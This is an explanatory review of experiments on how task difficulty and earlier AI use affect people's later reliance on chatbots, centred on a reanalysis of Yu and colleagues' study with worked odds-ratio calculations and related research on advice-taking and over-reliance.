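# How the difficulty of earlier tasks affects later reliance on AI

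## What counts as reliance on AI, and how could earlier tasks change it?

Reliance on AI is the use of an AI system for a task that a person could do alone, such as fixing a sentence, adding up a bill or drafting a report. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study it because using AI can be a poor choice. The answer may be wrong, using the chatbot may take longer than doing the task, and people may lose skills they stop practising. Much of this research looks at one decision at a time, but a smaller body of work follows people across several tasks in a row. People who have just used AI on one task are more likely to use it on the next. It is much less clear whether the earlier task's difficulty matters, or whether it matters if the person did that task with AI or alone.

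Experiments on this question have two parts. People first do exposure tasks, where the experimenter decides whether they work with AI, and then do test tasks, where they choose whether to use AI. Carryover is the effect of the exposure tasks on that choice.

### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

To count reliance, an experimenter needs a rule for when someone has used the AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which varied both the difficulty of earlier tasks and the way people did them, counts a single prompt to the chatbot as use. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats very different uses as the same. Some participants only wanted to check an answer they already had, and others prompted out of curiosity and ignored the reply, yet they count the same as someone who pasted in the question and copied out the answer. The rule measures behaviour, which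 *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates from trust, a state of mind. A person can have doubts about a chatbot and still use it to save time.

Over-reliance is a judgement about how a person relies on AI. Under the common definition, given by Ibrahim and colleagues, a person over-relies by accepting a wrong output or by handing over a task when that is undesirable. For a task as small as adding two numbers, "undesirable" mostly means pointless, because using the AI doesn't save time or effort or improve accuracy.

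Calling a choice pointless requires a benchmark, and research on reminders has an unusually clear one. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which people earn points for remembering items, either from memory or with reminders, which earn fewer points per item. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders. If each remembered item earns 10 points from memory and 5 with a reminder, memory earns an average of 5.5 points per item and reminders earn 5, so choosing reminders is over-reliance. If reminders earn 6 points per item, they become the better choice. Yu and colleagues used a looser benchmark, comparing the average time of people who used AI with that of people who worked alone. This comparison can show that AI did not save time on average, but not that it failed to save time for any particular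 person.

Dependence is a stronger claim than either, because it means reliance that lasts and that makes working without AI harder or less likely. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as a failure in a single instance and overdependence as a pattern that extended use can produce, and they note that each can arise without the other. Self-reports also point to a pattern over time. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them described themselves as dependent. Those 74 differed from the rest in how often they turned to AI and how much their use had grown, but not in the length of their sessions. They also tended to disagree with the statements on existing dependence scales, so there is not yet a settled way to measure dependence.

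An experiment that lasts one session can therefore show reliance and, given a benchmark, over-reliance, but not dependence. Someone who reopens the chatbot two minutes after using it may well work alone the next morning, which the session would not capture. Even several weeks may be too short. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, and self-reported dependency had not measurably risen by the end. Those conversations were about feelings and relationships, not arithmetic or spelling, so the comparison is loose.

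### Why people hand work to a tool

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as physical action that changes what a task requires of the mind so that it demands less, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Using a chatbot fits this definition less well, because a note stores what someone has already thought, whereas generative AI produces the answer. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* centres its argument on this difference. Findings about notes and reminders may therefore apply only partly to AI.

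The usual explanation of offloading is that people weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) turned this explanation into a computational model. In the model, memory has limited room, so keeping one item there means leaving out another. Setting a reminder takes a little physical effort but no room in memory. A person weighs these drawbacks against the value of remembering and picks the better option. Experiments broadly fit this explanation. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* (Chiu and Gilbert, 2023), people set fewer reminders when setting them took more effort, whether they had few items to remember or many. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people who could save some word pairs on a computer saved the most difficult ones.

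Applied to AI, the account says that people use the aid when they expect working alone to cost more than using the aid. A simple version adds up seconds and effort:

cost = time + (seconds one would give up to avoid a point of effort) × effort

When Yu and colleagues set the sum 27 + 56 as one of their tasks, at least a fifth of the participants who were free to choose prompted the chatbot for it. The figures in the following example are invented, but the time allowed for mental arithmetic is about right, since eleven healthy adults in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* needed about 2.5 seconds per addition sum. Suppose that working alone takes 5 seconds, including typing the answer, and feels like a 2 on a seven-point effort scale. Using the chatbot takes 10 seconds (five to type the prompt, two to wait, three to read the reply and copy it) and feels like a 1.5. If the person would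 give up 4 seconds to avoid a point of effort, working alone is equivalent to 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 seconds and using the chatbot to 10 + 4 × 1.5 = 16 seconds. Working alone is the better choice unless the person would give up more than 10 seconds to avoid a point of effort.

A longer sum, such as 27 + 56 + 32 + 76 + 189 + 672 + 328, might take 50 seconds alone at an effort of 4, and 20 seconds with the chatbot at an effort of 1.5. If each point of effort counts as 4 seconds, the totals are 66 and 26, so using the chatbot is much better. Yu and colleagues measured a similar time saving from AI on this sum, about 31 seconds. Across all their easy tasks, however, people took an average of 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with AI.

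In this account, the choice depends on what the person expects, and expectations can be wrong. If the person facing 27 + 56 believes the chatbot will take 4 seconds in all, its expected cost falls to 4 + 6 = 10, below the 13 for working alone, so the person chooses it and loses time. Beliefs do seem to influence such choices even when they are wrong. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people's predictions of their own memory performance were unrelated to their actual accuracy but still forecast who would set reminders.

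The example above leaves out checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who delegates a task but also spends effort verifying and correcting the output. For 27 + 56, verifying the chatbot's answer means doing the sum, so a careful user saves no effort. Delegation looks better when an answer is slow to produce and quick to check, as with a word on the tip of one's tongue.

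Earlier tasks could change almost any part of this calculation, including how long a person thinks AI takes, how tiring working alone seems, and how much they would give up to avoid the effort. Earlier tasks could also lead a person to skip the calculation and repeat whatever they did last.

### What makes a task hard

"Hard" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can come apart.

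Researchers measure difficulty by how long people take and how often they make mistakes. Sums that need a carry, such as 27 + 56, take longer and produce more errors than sums that don't, and the brain-imaging work in *Categorical and continuous* builds on this pattern. Yu and colleagues wrote an easy and a hard version of twelve kinds of task (for example, name one Olympic medalist, or name five) and then checked whether the hard versions were harder. The hard version took longer in all but one pair, and people rated it as more effortful in every pair. But all of the tasks take under five minutes alone, so the "hard" versions are only harder than trivial, and not as hard as a tax return or a proof.

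Perceived difficulty is how hard a task seems to the person doing it. This is the kind of difficulty that enters the cost-benefit calculation, and AI can change it. In the randomized experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with an AI assistant were about 7 percentage points more likely than people without one to call the task easy or very easy, although the evidence for this difference was weak (significant only at the 10% level). This complicates studies of earlier difficulty, because a hard exposure task may not feel hard to someone who does it with AI.

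Difficulty also depends on the person's skill. One participant told Yu and colleagues, "I used AI for the first task because I'm not great at math." Another did the arithmetic mentally because that was quicker than typing a prompt. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025) had students listen to sets of two to ten letters, which they could write down if they wished. Students with weaker short-term memory wrote letters down more often than others, but only for medium-sized sets, presumably because almost everyone can remember two letters and almost no one can remember ten. So the same "hard" task is harder for some people than for others, and group averages can hide an effect that exists only for people near the limit of their ability.

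### The experiment the question calls for

An ideal experiment would independently vary exposure difficulty (hard or easy), exposure mode (AI or alone) and test difficulty (hard or easy), which makes eight combinations. Since the same person can do both hard and easy test tasks, four exposure groups are enough, plus a fifth group that does no exposure tasks. The fifth group helps show whether using AI raises later use or working alone lowers it. The experimenter must assign people to groups at random, because people who choose to use AI already differ from those who don't. The AI should answer correctly throughout, since seeing it make a mistake could also change how much people rely on it. Ideally, the experimenter would also test people again some days later. Yu and colleagues used these five groups, but all of their test tasks were easy and came straight after the exposure tasks.

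There are four main ideas about what such an experiment would find.

| Idea | Predicted later use of AI | Where it should show most |
|---|---|---|
| Help on hard tasks teaches people that AI is valuable | Higher after hard tasks with AI than after easy tasks with AI | Hard test tasks |
| Help on easy tasks makes AI the default for everything | Higher after easy tasks with AI than after hard tasks with AI | Easy test tasks |
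| Hard work alone drives people to AI | Higher after hard tasks alone than after easy tasks alone | Hard test tasks |
| Only the mode matters | Higher after AI than after working alone, whatever the difficulty | Hard and easy alike |

The idea that people learn AI's value from hard tasks follows most directly from the cost-benefit account. Someone who notices that they saved half a minute by using a chatbot on a seven-number sum has a reason to use it again. By the same reasoning, people who use AI on 27 + 56 and notice that it was slower than doing the sum themselves should use it less on the next easy task, perhaps less than people who did no exposure tasks. If they use it more, they are not learning accurately from the time it took.

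The idea that AI becomes a default depends on which tasks people consider too small for it. A person who has used AI only for hard tasks can still think of it as a tool for hard tasks, but someone who has asked it for 27 + 56 will find it difficult to name a task that is too small.

Research on reminders suggests how working alone on hard tasks might affect later reliance on AI. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had easier practice trials became more confident in their memory, and the more confident they became, the less they relied on reminders. Struggling alone with a hard task might likewise make people rely more on AI, or it might make them rely less if they eventually succeed.

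If only the mode matters, the most likely reason is perseveration, which means continuing to use a strategy after the reason for it is gone.

The idea about hard work alone concerns people who had no AI in the exposure tasks, so it could be true alongside any of the others. If later AI use were the same after hard and easy tasks done with AI, difficulty might be irrelevant, the lesson from hard tasks and the habit from easy ones might cancel out, or the experiment might have been too small to detect the difference.

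### Log-odds and odds ratios

Most of these studies report their main results using odds rather than differences in percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that a third of people use AI on a test task after working alone, and half do so after working with AI. The odds are (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5 in the first case and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Statistical models usually give the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 0.69, which is a difference in log-odds. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means less use. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the reported figure gives the odds ratio, as the statistics primer *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains.

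Many of the models also give each participant their own baseline. The resulting odds ratios describe a change for a person with a given baseline, and they tend to be larger than odds ratios calculated from the group percentages.

The same odds ratio can mean different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. This matters when comparing hard and easy tasks, because people start from different rates of AI use on each. Suppose that exposure to AI doubled the odds of later use (an odds ratio of 2) on both easy and hard test tasks. If use started at 10% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, it would rise to 18% and 67%. Carryover would be 8 percentage points on easy tasks and 17 on hard ones, even though the odds ratio was the same.

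## Do people use AI more when the task in front of them is harder?

People use AI more on hard tasks than on easy ones in most experiments that compare the two. We need to consider the difficulty of the current task before that of earlier tasks, because someone who opens a chatbot for a long sum may be reacting to the sum rather than to anything they did before it.

### Easy and difficult versions of the same task

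In the first of their three studies, Yu and colleagues measured how the difficulty of the current task affects AI use. They recruited a representative sample of 498 US adults through the survey platform Prolific and gave each person four tasks, randomly assigning the easy or difficult version of each. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared just below the answer box, and participants could prompt it however they liked or ignore it.

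The 24 tasks cover four kinds of work that people bring to AI: finding information, processing it, following a procedure and writing. In one procedure task, people work out what day it will be two days after a Monday or, in the difficult version, what month it will be 15 months after April. In another, they find the spelling mistake in a nine-word sentence or in a 134-word passage. In one writing task, they review a water bottle in either one sentence or five sentences that cover pros, cons and alternatives. The month question takes more thought, the longer passage more reading and the longer review more typing, so the overall averages combine different kinds of difficulty.

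Participants used the chatbot on 38% of the easy tasks and 57% of the difficult ones, so the odds of use were a little more than twice as high on difficult tasks. The 38% is perhaps more striking, because the easy tasks take only minutes without AI, and using it did not measurably save time or effort in this study.

These averages include the roughly 17.5% of participants who used AI on all four tasks and the 20.7% who never used it. A few of these people may have been given only difficult or only easy tasks, so they were not necessarily all indifferent to difficulty. Among the rest, more people leaned towards using AI on difficult tasks than on easy ones. The odds of using AI rose by about 30% for each extra point on a ten-point scale of optimism about AI, but how much people enjoy thinking had no detectable effect.

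Perceived difficulty is also associated with AI use when every task is easy. In their third study, Yu and colleagues gave people only easy test tasks and afterwards asked how difficult they had seemed. Each additional point of difficulty on a seven-point scale was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of having used AI. One participant explained, "The second task took more effort, therefore I chose to use AI." Because people rated the tasks after doing them, the ratings may partly reflect how they did them, so this is weaker evidence than comparisons between randomly assigned easy and difficult versions.

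### What people say they would do

Yu and colleagues also asked a separate sample of people whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with help from an AI model, and treated the answers as predictions of AI use.

| | Chose AI when asked | Used AI when doing the task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Difficult tasks | 46% | 57% | 11 points |

People asked whether they would use AI distinguished more sharply between easy and difficult tasks (a 26-point difference) than people who did the tasks (19 points). Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to name the day two days after Monday, but 54% of the people who did the first task and 21% of those who did the second used it. Actual use was significantly higher than stated preference on eight of the twelve easy tasks and three of the twelve difficult ones, although the researchers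 estimated that the largest gap was on a difficult task, finding five other words for "enjoy".

This comparison between groups cannot show that any particular person misjudged their own use of AI, because nobody both stated a preference and then faced the choice. Suppose each group has 100 people considering the same easy task, and 20 in one group say they would use AI, while 38 in the other group use it. This gap could arise if 18 people in every hundred would say they'd work alone and then use AI, while everyone else would do as they said. It could also arise if 30 would do that and another 12 would say they'd use AI and then work alone. Yu and colleagues accepted this limit on purpose, because people who have just said they would rather work alone may then do so to be consistent.

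The question also doesn't quite match the behaviour. A single prompt counts as use, so someone who would rather think of a synonym alone and then check it with AI would truthfully answer "independently" and still count as an AI user. People who did the tasks had a chatbot in front of them, while people who stated a preference had to imagine one. One participant in the third study wrote, "I used AI because it was there." Some of the gap may therefore come from convenience and curiosity rather than a mistaken belief.

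The claim that the gap is larger on easy tasks is also fragile. When Yu and colleagues removed the people who had always or never used AI, 308 of the 498 remained. Use still exceeded stated preference on both easy and difficult tasks, but the difference between the two gaps fell from 0.69 to 0.23 in log-odds and was no longer significant. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, but that does not explain why it shrank by two thirds. The researchers suggest that people who use AI for everything, without much thought, had produced much of the extra gap on easy tasks. However, the check compares a group selected for mixed behaviour with an unselected group of people stating preferences. I would not rely much on the extra gap for easy tasks, but the general gap remains after the exclusions.

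People describe their own habits in similar terms in two other studies. Most participants in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), who decided how to allocate tasks, said they had not wanted an AI's help with those decisions. Those who gave a reason usually said that the task was simple enough or that the decision was theirs to make. The heavy users interviewed for *Beyond Tools* (2025) described handing challenging tasks to language models, and one of them, a PhD student, had a ranking of which activities he could delegate completely. But they also consulted the models for reassurance about choices they had nearly made already, which has little to do with difficulty. Both studies rely on self-reports, and results from the synonym task suggest these may be unreliable when the task is easy.

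### Help from people and from simple tools

The effect of difficulty is much larger in some experiments without AI. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, had 120 people memorise the positions of target circles in an array of 60 and click on them after a five-second delay. Participants first did this alone. Later they could click on a picture of a helper at any point in a trial to have the helper make the remaining guesses. The helpers were computer programs that the researchers presented as people. Participants asked for help on 43% of trials with five targets and 86% of trials with ten.

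They also asked for help proportionally earlier on the harder trials, after using 66% of their guesses on average, compared with 85% on the easier ones. That is about 6.6 guesses out of ten and 4.3 out of five, so they still made more guesses themselves on the harder trials before handing over the rest. Trials without a request count as 100%, which raises both averages. People seem to have clicked on the circles they remembered and asked for help when they couldn't remember any more.

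How sensible it was to ask for more help on harder trials depended on the helper. One helper was right on about 83% of guesses and the other on about 17%, and participants had seen a video in which the first easily beat the second at a memory game. They asked the better helper more often (on 76% of trials, against 53%), but difficulty raised requests to both, with no detectable difference in the size of the increase. Only the better helper improved people's scores. Still, asking the worse one did not reduce the chance of a correct answer for someone who no longer remembered any targets, because a random click on a ten-target trial has at best a 10 in 60 chance of being right, which is also about 17%.

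Difficulty had a far smaller effect in *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (Aust, Weis and Kunde, 2025). The 36 participants judged whether two patterns of black squares were identical or mirror images, and could rotate one pattern in their heads or by turning a knob. They used the knob on 54.4% of trials with complex patterns and 50.6% of trials with simple ones. The angle between the patterns mattered more. Each extra 50 degrees raised the odds of using the knob by about 36%.

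Complexity probably had a small effect because complex patterns also took longer to judge with the knob, since people still had to compare them once they were lined up. In the cost-benefit account, difficulty should increase people's use of an aid only to the extent that it makes working alone harder than working with the aid. In Yu and colleagues' colour questions, for example, naming the mixture of six colours is harder than naming the mixture of black and white, but the chatbot slowed people down on both.

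### How much weight people give to advice

People can rely on an aid by choosing to consult it or by following its advice. Research on advice mostly measures whether people follow it, because participants usually receive the advice whether they want it or not.

An early and much-cited result on difficulty and advice is no longer safe to rely on. Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006; journal version 2007) that people give advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, even when they have to seek it out. On the paper's Many Co-Authors page, which records who handled its data, Moore wrote in 2024 that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data. He added that he had never had the raw data, that a replication had failed to confirm the results, and that he was unsure whether the claims were true.

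Better evidence comes from Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, who ran three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people in all. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw a piece of advice, and then estimated again. Each person saw five easy and five hard pictures, with crowds ranging from 15 to 5,000 people. The advice came with one of two labels, an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people, but was otherwise the same. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

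weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and changes the estimate to 240, the weight is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

In the first experiment, hard pictures raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.13 when it was labelled as coming from a crowd and by about 0.17 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Difficulty therefore mostly made people more willing to take advice from either source, with a small extra increase for algorithms. That extra increase was between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. It is less settled than the general effect, because earlier researchers had found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, or even reduced it.

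In the first two experiments the advice was always correct, so people were right to follow it more on hard pictures. The third experiment tested bad advice by giving people twice the true number for half of the pictures. On easy pictures, people gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than bad advice. On hard pictures, Bogert and colleagues' coefficients imply that this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. This is probably because people looking at a picture of 15 people can easily tell that 30 is wrong, but few can tell 2,000 people from 4,000 by eye.

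### When the AI is wrong

The same problem appears with AI advice on written material. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options (teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist). Above each biography was an answer from a simple text classifier, not a language model. The classifier was right about 74% of the time in the main part of the experiment, and the researchers looked at what people did when it was wrong.

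They defined difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the share of answers each of the five options would get from random guessing. Of the 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong, the easiest had 92% of people choosing the same profession, which gives a difficulty of 0.1, and the hardest had 47%, which gives about 0.66. The measure captures how hard it is to choose between plausible answers, not how much work a task takes.

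People agreed with the AI when it was wrong more often on harder biographies. The odds of agreeing nearly doubled with each 0.1 step on the difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 1 (odds ratio 581 across the whole scale). Even on the easiest biographies, where people could have made the decision themselves, they chose the wrong answer more often when the AI suggested it than when they had no AI.

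The steepness overstates how much more the AI influenced hard decisions, though. When 92% of people working alone agree on a different profession, at most 8% can choose the AI's wrong answer on their own, but when only 47% agree, many more can. Some people who agreed with the AI on hard biographies would have given the same wrong answer anyway, and a raw agreement rate counts them as over-relying. It is safer to conclude that people accept more wrong answers on hard decisions, and that AI increases how many they accept at every level of difficulty.

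### Do explanations help?

One common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to have the AI explain its answers so that people can spot the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing about half of their participants which words in each biography had counted most for and against the classifier's answer. On easy decisions, people who saw these highlights were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. The benefit shrank as decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones, where the highlights may even have slightly increased agreement with wrong answers.

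The researchers argue that people need some idea of the right answer to check an AI against. A reader who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the classifier relied on the wrong words, but the same highlights seem plausible to a reader who can't decide between surgeon and physician. The statistical support for this pattern is moderate. The effect of explanations on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When the researchers compared decisions with and without AI separately for easy, medium and hard biographies, they found no significant difference between people who saw explanations and people who did not.

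Explanations do help with some hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in the more complex mazes. A complex maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear solution, and an explanation can make a proposed route quick to check. A long sum broken into steps is similar, since each step is easy to check. Choosing between two plausible diagnoses is more like the task with the biographies.

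Language models complicate this further because they usually give a fluent justification with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

In that 2025 paper, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The study did not vary difficulty, so it does not show whether easy questions are an exception.

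*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested participants on six obscure questions about films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix". Researchers chose questions that people would struggle with and that a language model was likely to answer with an invention. Some participants could consult the model and others could not. AI advice made people less willing to say that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. Because all six questions were hard, the experiment cannot show that difficulty caused this effect, though hard questions are the ones where "I don't know" is most often the right answer.

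A more direct test is under way in *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026 that varies both the difficulty of reasoning tasks and whether the AI's recommendation is correct. About 600 participants are planned in China and the United States, and the registration lists no results yet. Because every task comes with a recommendation, the trial will measure how people respond to AI answers on hard and easy tasks, not whether they would have asked for them.

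## Does AI help on hard tasks raise later use more than AI help on easy tasks?

AI help on hard tasks did not raise later use more than help on easy tasks in the one experiment that tests this directly. People who had just done two hard tasks with AI used it somewhat less on the next tasks than people who had done two easy tasks with AI, although the difference could easily be chance. Having used AI at all did have a clear effect on later use.

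### How the experiment worked

In their third study, Yu and colleagues again recruited a representative sample of US adults through Prolific and randomly assigned the 592 participants to five groups. Four groups each did two exposure tasks under different conditions: hard tasks with AI, hard tasks alone, easy tasks with AI, or easy tasks alone. The fifth group, the control, filled in a long personality questionnaire instead. An even split would put about 118 people in each group.

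Everyone then did two easy test tasks with an optional chatbot on the page. Because people use AI more on harder tasks, giving every group easy ones meant that the groups differed only in what they had done before.

The tasks came from six of the twelve kinds in the first study, and nobody did the same kind twice, so any effect had to carry over from one kind of task to another. Someone in the group that did hard tasks with AI might have added seven numbers and found five other words for "enjoy" with the chatbot, and then had to name an Olympic medallist and write three sentences about a runaway trolley. If they learned that the chatbot is quick at long sums, they never got a second sum to use it on. This makes the design a good test of whether people become more willing to use AI in general, but a poor one of whether they learn which tasks it is good for.

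People in the AI groups had to prompt the chatbot during the exposure tasks, even if they preferred not to. This requirement is artificial, but without it the AI groups would have consisted of people already inclined to use AI.

### Using AI led to more AI use

People who had done the exposure tasks with AI used it on 44.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The odds of using AI were 0.80 (0.445 ÷ 0.555) and 0.38 (0.277 ÷ 0.723), which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. Each person did two test tasks, so the difference is roughly one extra use of AI for every three people.

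Yu and colleagues' statistical model estimates the effect at 0.54 in log-odds, but this is probably only half the real gap. Taken as the whole gap, 0.54 would mean an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is smaller than the ratio calculated from the raw percentages. A model that gives each participant their own baseline should produce a larger ratio. The paper's appendix also compares each AI group with each group that worked alone, and those four differences average 1.09, almost exactly twice 0.54. The coefficient would be half the gap if the model coded the two modes as +1 and −1. If so, the odds ratio for a person with a given baseline is about 3.

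The effect was nearly the same size on the first and second test tasks. The second result adds less evidence than it seems to, because people had already made a free choice on the first test task and many may have repeated it.

On average, the extra use did not save time or effort. People who used AI on the test tasks took about 7 seconds longer than people who worked alone, and reported slightly more effort. But people chose whether to use AI, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between exposure groups. For example, someone who struggles with arithmetic might take longer than average with the chatbot, and even longer without it.

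### Did AI raise later use, or did working alone lower it?

The gap between 44.5% and 27.7% could arise in either way, and the control group helps to tell the two apart. The table compares each exposure group's later AI use with the control group's. The odds ratios and intervals are calculated from the log-odds and standard errors that Yu and colleagues published.

| Exposure tasks | Difference from control (log-odds) | Odds ratio (rough 95% interval) | Corrected p |
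|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with AI | +1.33 | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 0.0001 |
| Hard, with AI | +0.87 | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.3) | 0.04 |
| Hard, alone | +0.11 | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) | 1 |
| Easy, alone | −0.10 | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.6) | 1 |

Three of these differences have the opposite sign in the published table. The table labels each row as the control group minus the exposure group, so a group that used AI more than the control group should have a negative number. Only the row for easy tasks with AI follows that rule. Read literally, the row for hard tasks with AI would mean that the control group used AI more, which contradicts both the paper's text and the rest of the table. The group that did easy tasks with AI is 1.33 above the control group and 0.46 above the group that did hard tasks with AI, so the latter is 0.87 above the control group. With the signs given here, all ten published comparisons are consistent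 to within rounding.

Both AI groups used AI more than the control group, and both groups that worked alone used it about as much as the control group. So AI exposure seems to have created the gap by raising later use. Yu and colleagues suggest that interventions may therefore need to change what people believe about AI.

The comparison with the control group is too imprecise to support that suggestion firmly. Combining the two groups that worked alone and comparing them with the control group gives an odds ratio of almost exactly 1, but with a rough interval from 0.6 to 1.7. Working alone could therefore have cut the odds of later AI use by as much as 40% without this experiment detecting it. Two tasks of about a minute each are also very little practice at working alone.

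The control group also did the test tasks first and second, while everyone else did them third and fourth. This would matter if people rely on AI more as a session goes on, and there is a little evidence that they do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose how much of each task in a series of video items they intended to hand over to an AI. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task (95% interval 2% to 45%), although participants' trust in the AI showed no such trend. The researchers call the result exploratory and could not tell whether people had learned the task, become more comfortable with the AI, or got tired.

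If the same drift occurred in Yu and colleagues' experiment, two extra tasks would have raised the odds of AI use by about half (1.22 × 1.22 = 1.49). The groups that worked alone should then have used AI more than the control group, but they did not. We can't tell from the experiment whether there was no such drift or working alone counteracted it. The comparison is also imperfect because choosing how much one intends to delegate is different from opening a chatbot.

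### Hard tasks with AI compared with easy tasks with AI

The remaining comparisons are between the exposure groups themselves. Again the odds ratios and intervals are calculations from the published figures.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds (standard error) | Odds ratio (rough 95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy with AI, against hard with AI | 0.46 (0.29) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.8) | 1 |
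| Hard with AI, against hard alone | 0.76 (0.30) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.9) | 0.12 |
| Easy with AI, against easy alone | 1.42 (0.31) | 4.1 (2.3 to 7.6) | below 0.0001 |
| Hard alone, against easy alone | 0.21 (0.31) | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.3) | 1 |

In two other comparisons, the conditions differed in both AI help and task difficulty. Doing easy tasks with AI led to more later AI use than doing hard tasks alone (1.22, p = 0.0007), and doing hard tasks with AI led to more than doing easy tasks alone (0.96, p = 0.02).

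The odds of using AI on the test tasks were about 1.6 times as high after easy tasks with AI as after hard tasks with AI (first row). The paper does not treat this as a real difference, and reports that the effect of AI exposure held whether people had done the easy or the hard tasks.

The two groups' results differed, but the reported p-value is 1 because it was corrected for multiple comparisons. Making ten comparisons gives ten chances of a fluke, so a common correction is to multiply each p-value by ten and cap the result at 1. The published values fit this rule. Without the correction, the p-value for easy against hard tasks with AI is about 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if there were no real difference. The correction makes sense for someone searching all ten comparisons for any effect, but it is overly strict for someone who set out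 to answer only this question.

The interval, 0.9 to 2.8, is more informative than either p-value. The results are compatible with no difference and with easy tasks nearly tripling the odds of later use compared with hard ones. They are much less compatible with a large advantage for hard tasks, because even at the lower end of the interval, the odds of later use are only about 11% higher after hard tasks with AI than after easy tasks with AI.

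AI use was probably around eight percentage points higher after easy tasks with AI than after hard ones. The published comparisons come from the model with individual baselines, whose log-odds are about 1.5 times as large as those from the raw percentages. Dividing the published difference of 0.46 by that ratio gives AI use of roughly 48% after easy tasks and 41% after hard ones, with an interval from 2 points higher after hard tasks to 17 points higher after easy ones. The actual group percentages may differ from these estimates by a point or two.

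An estimate of 0.46 is about three and a half times as probable if the true difference is 0.46 as it is if there is no difference. This is weak support for easy tasks having the stronger effect, and it is the most favourable case for that view because it uses the value that fits the results best. The same estimate is more than 40 times as probable if there is no difference as it is if hard tasks have the stronger effect by the same amount. The experiment therefore does little to settle whether easy tasks have a stronger effect or difficulty is irrelevant, but it provides considerable evidence against hard tasks having the stronger effect, at least when the next task is easy.

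### Does AI exposure matter only after easy tasks?

In the other rows, the comparison with working alone is highly significant for easy tasks (p < 0.0001) and not significant for hard ones (p = 0.12). These results do not establish that AI exposure changes later behaviour only when the exposure tasks are easy.

These results do not establish that AI exposure raises later use more after easy tasks than after hard ones. The result for hard tasks misses significance only because of the correction; its uncorrected p-value is about 0.01, and its interval excludes an odds ratio of 1. Hard tasks with AI also led to significantly more use than in the control group, even after the correction. Comparing the effects of AI exposure after easy and hard tasks requires testing the difference between them, which is 1.42 − 0.76 = 0.66. Combining the published standard errors gives this difference a standard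 error of about 0.42, so its interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.5 and includes zero.

The 0.66 combines two differences. Among people who used AI, easy exposure tasks were associated with more later use than hard ones (0.46), while among people who worked alone, they were associated with less (0.21). Neither difference is significant, but because they run in opposite directions, an analysis that pooled the two groups would have partly cancelled them out.

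### How large would the experiment need to be?

Yu and colleagues chose their sample size to compare using AI with working alone. They calculated from pilot data that 490 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two. They did not choose the sample size to compare hard tasks with easy ones within the AI groups. That comparison includes only two fifths of the participants and involves a smaller effect.

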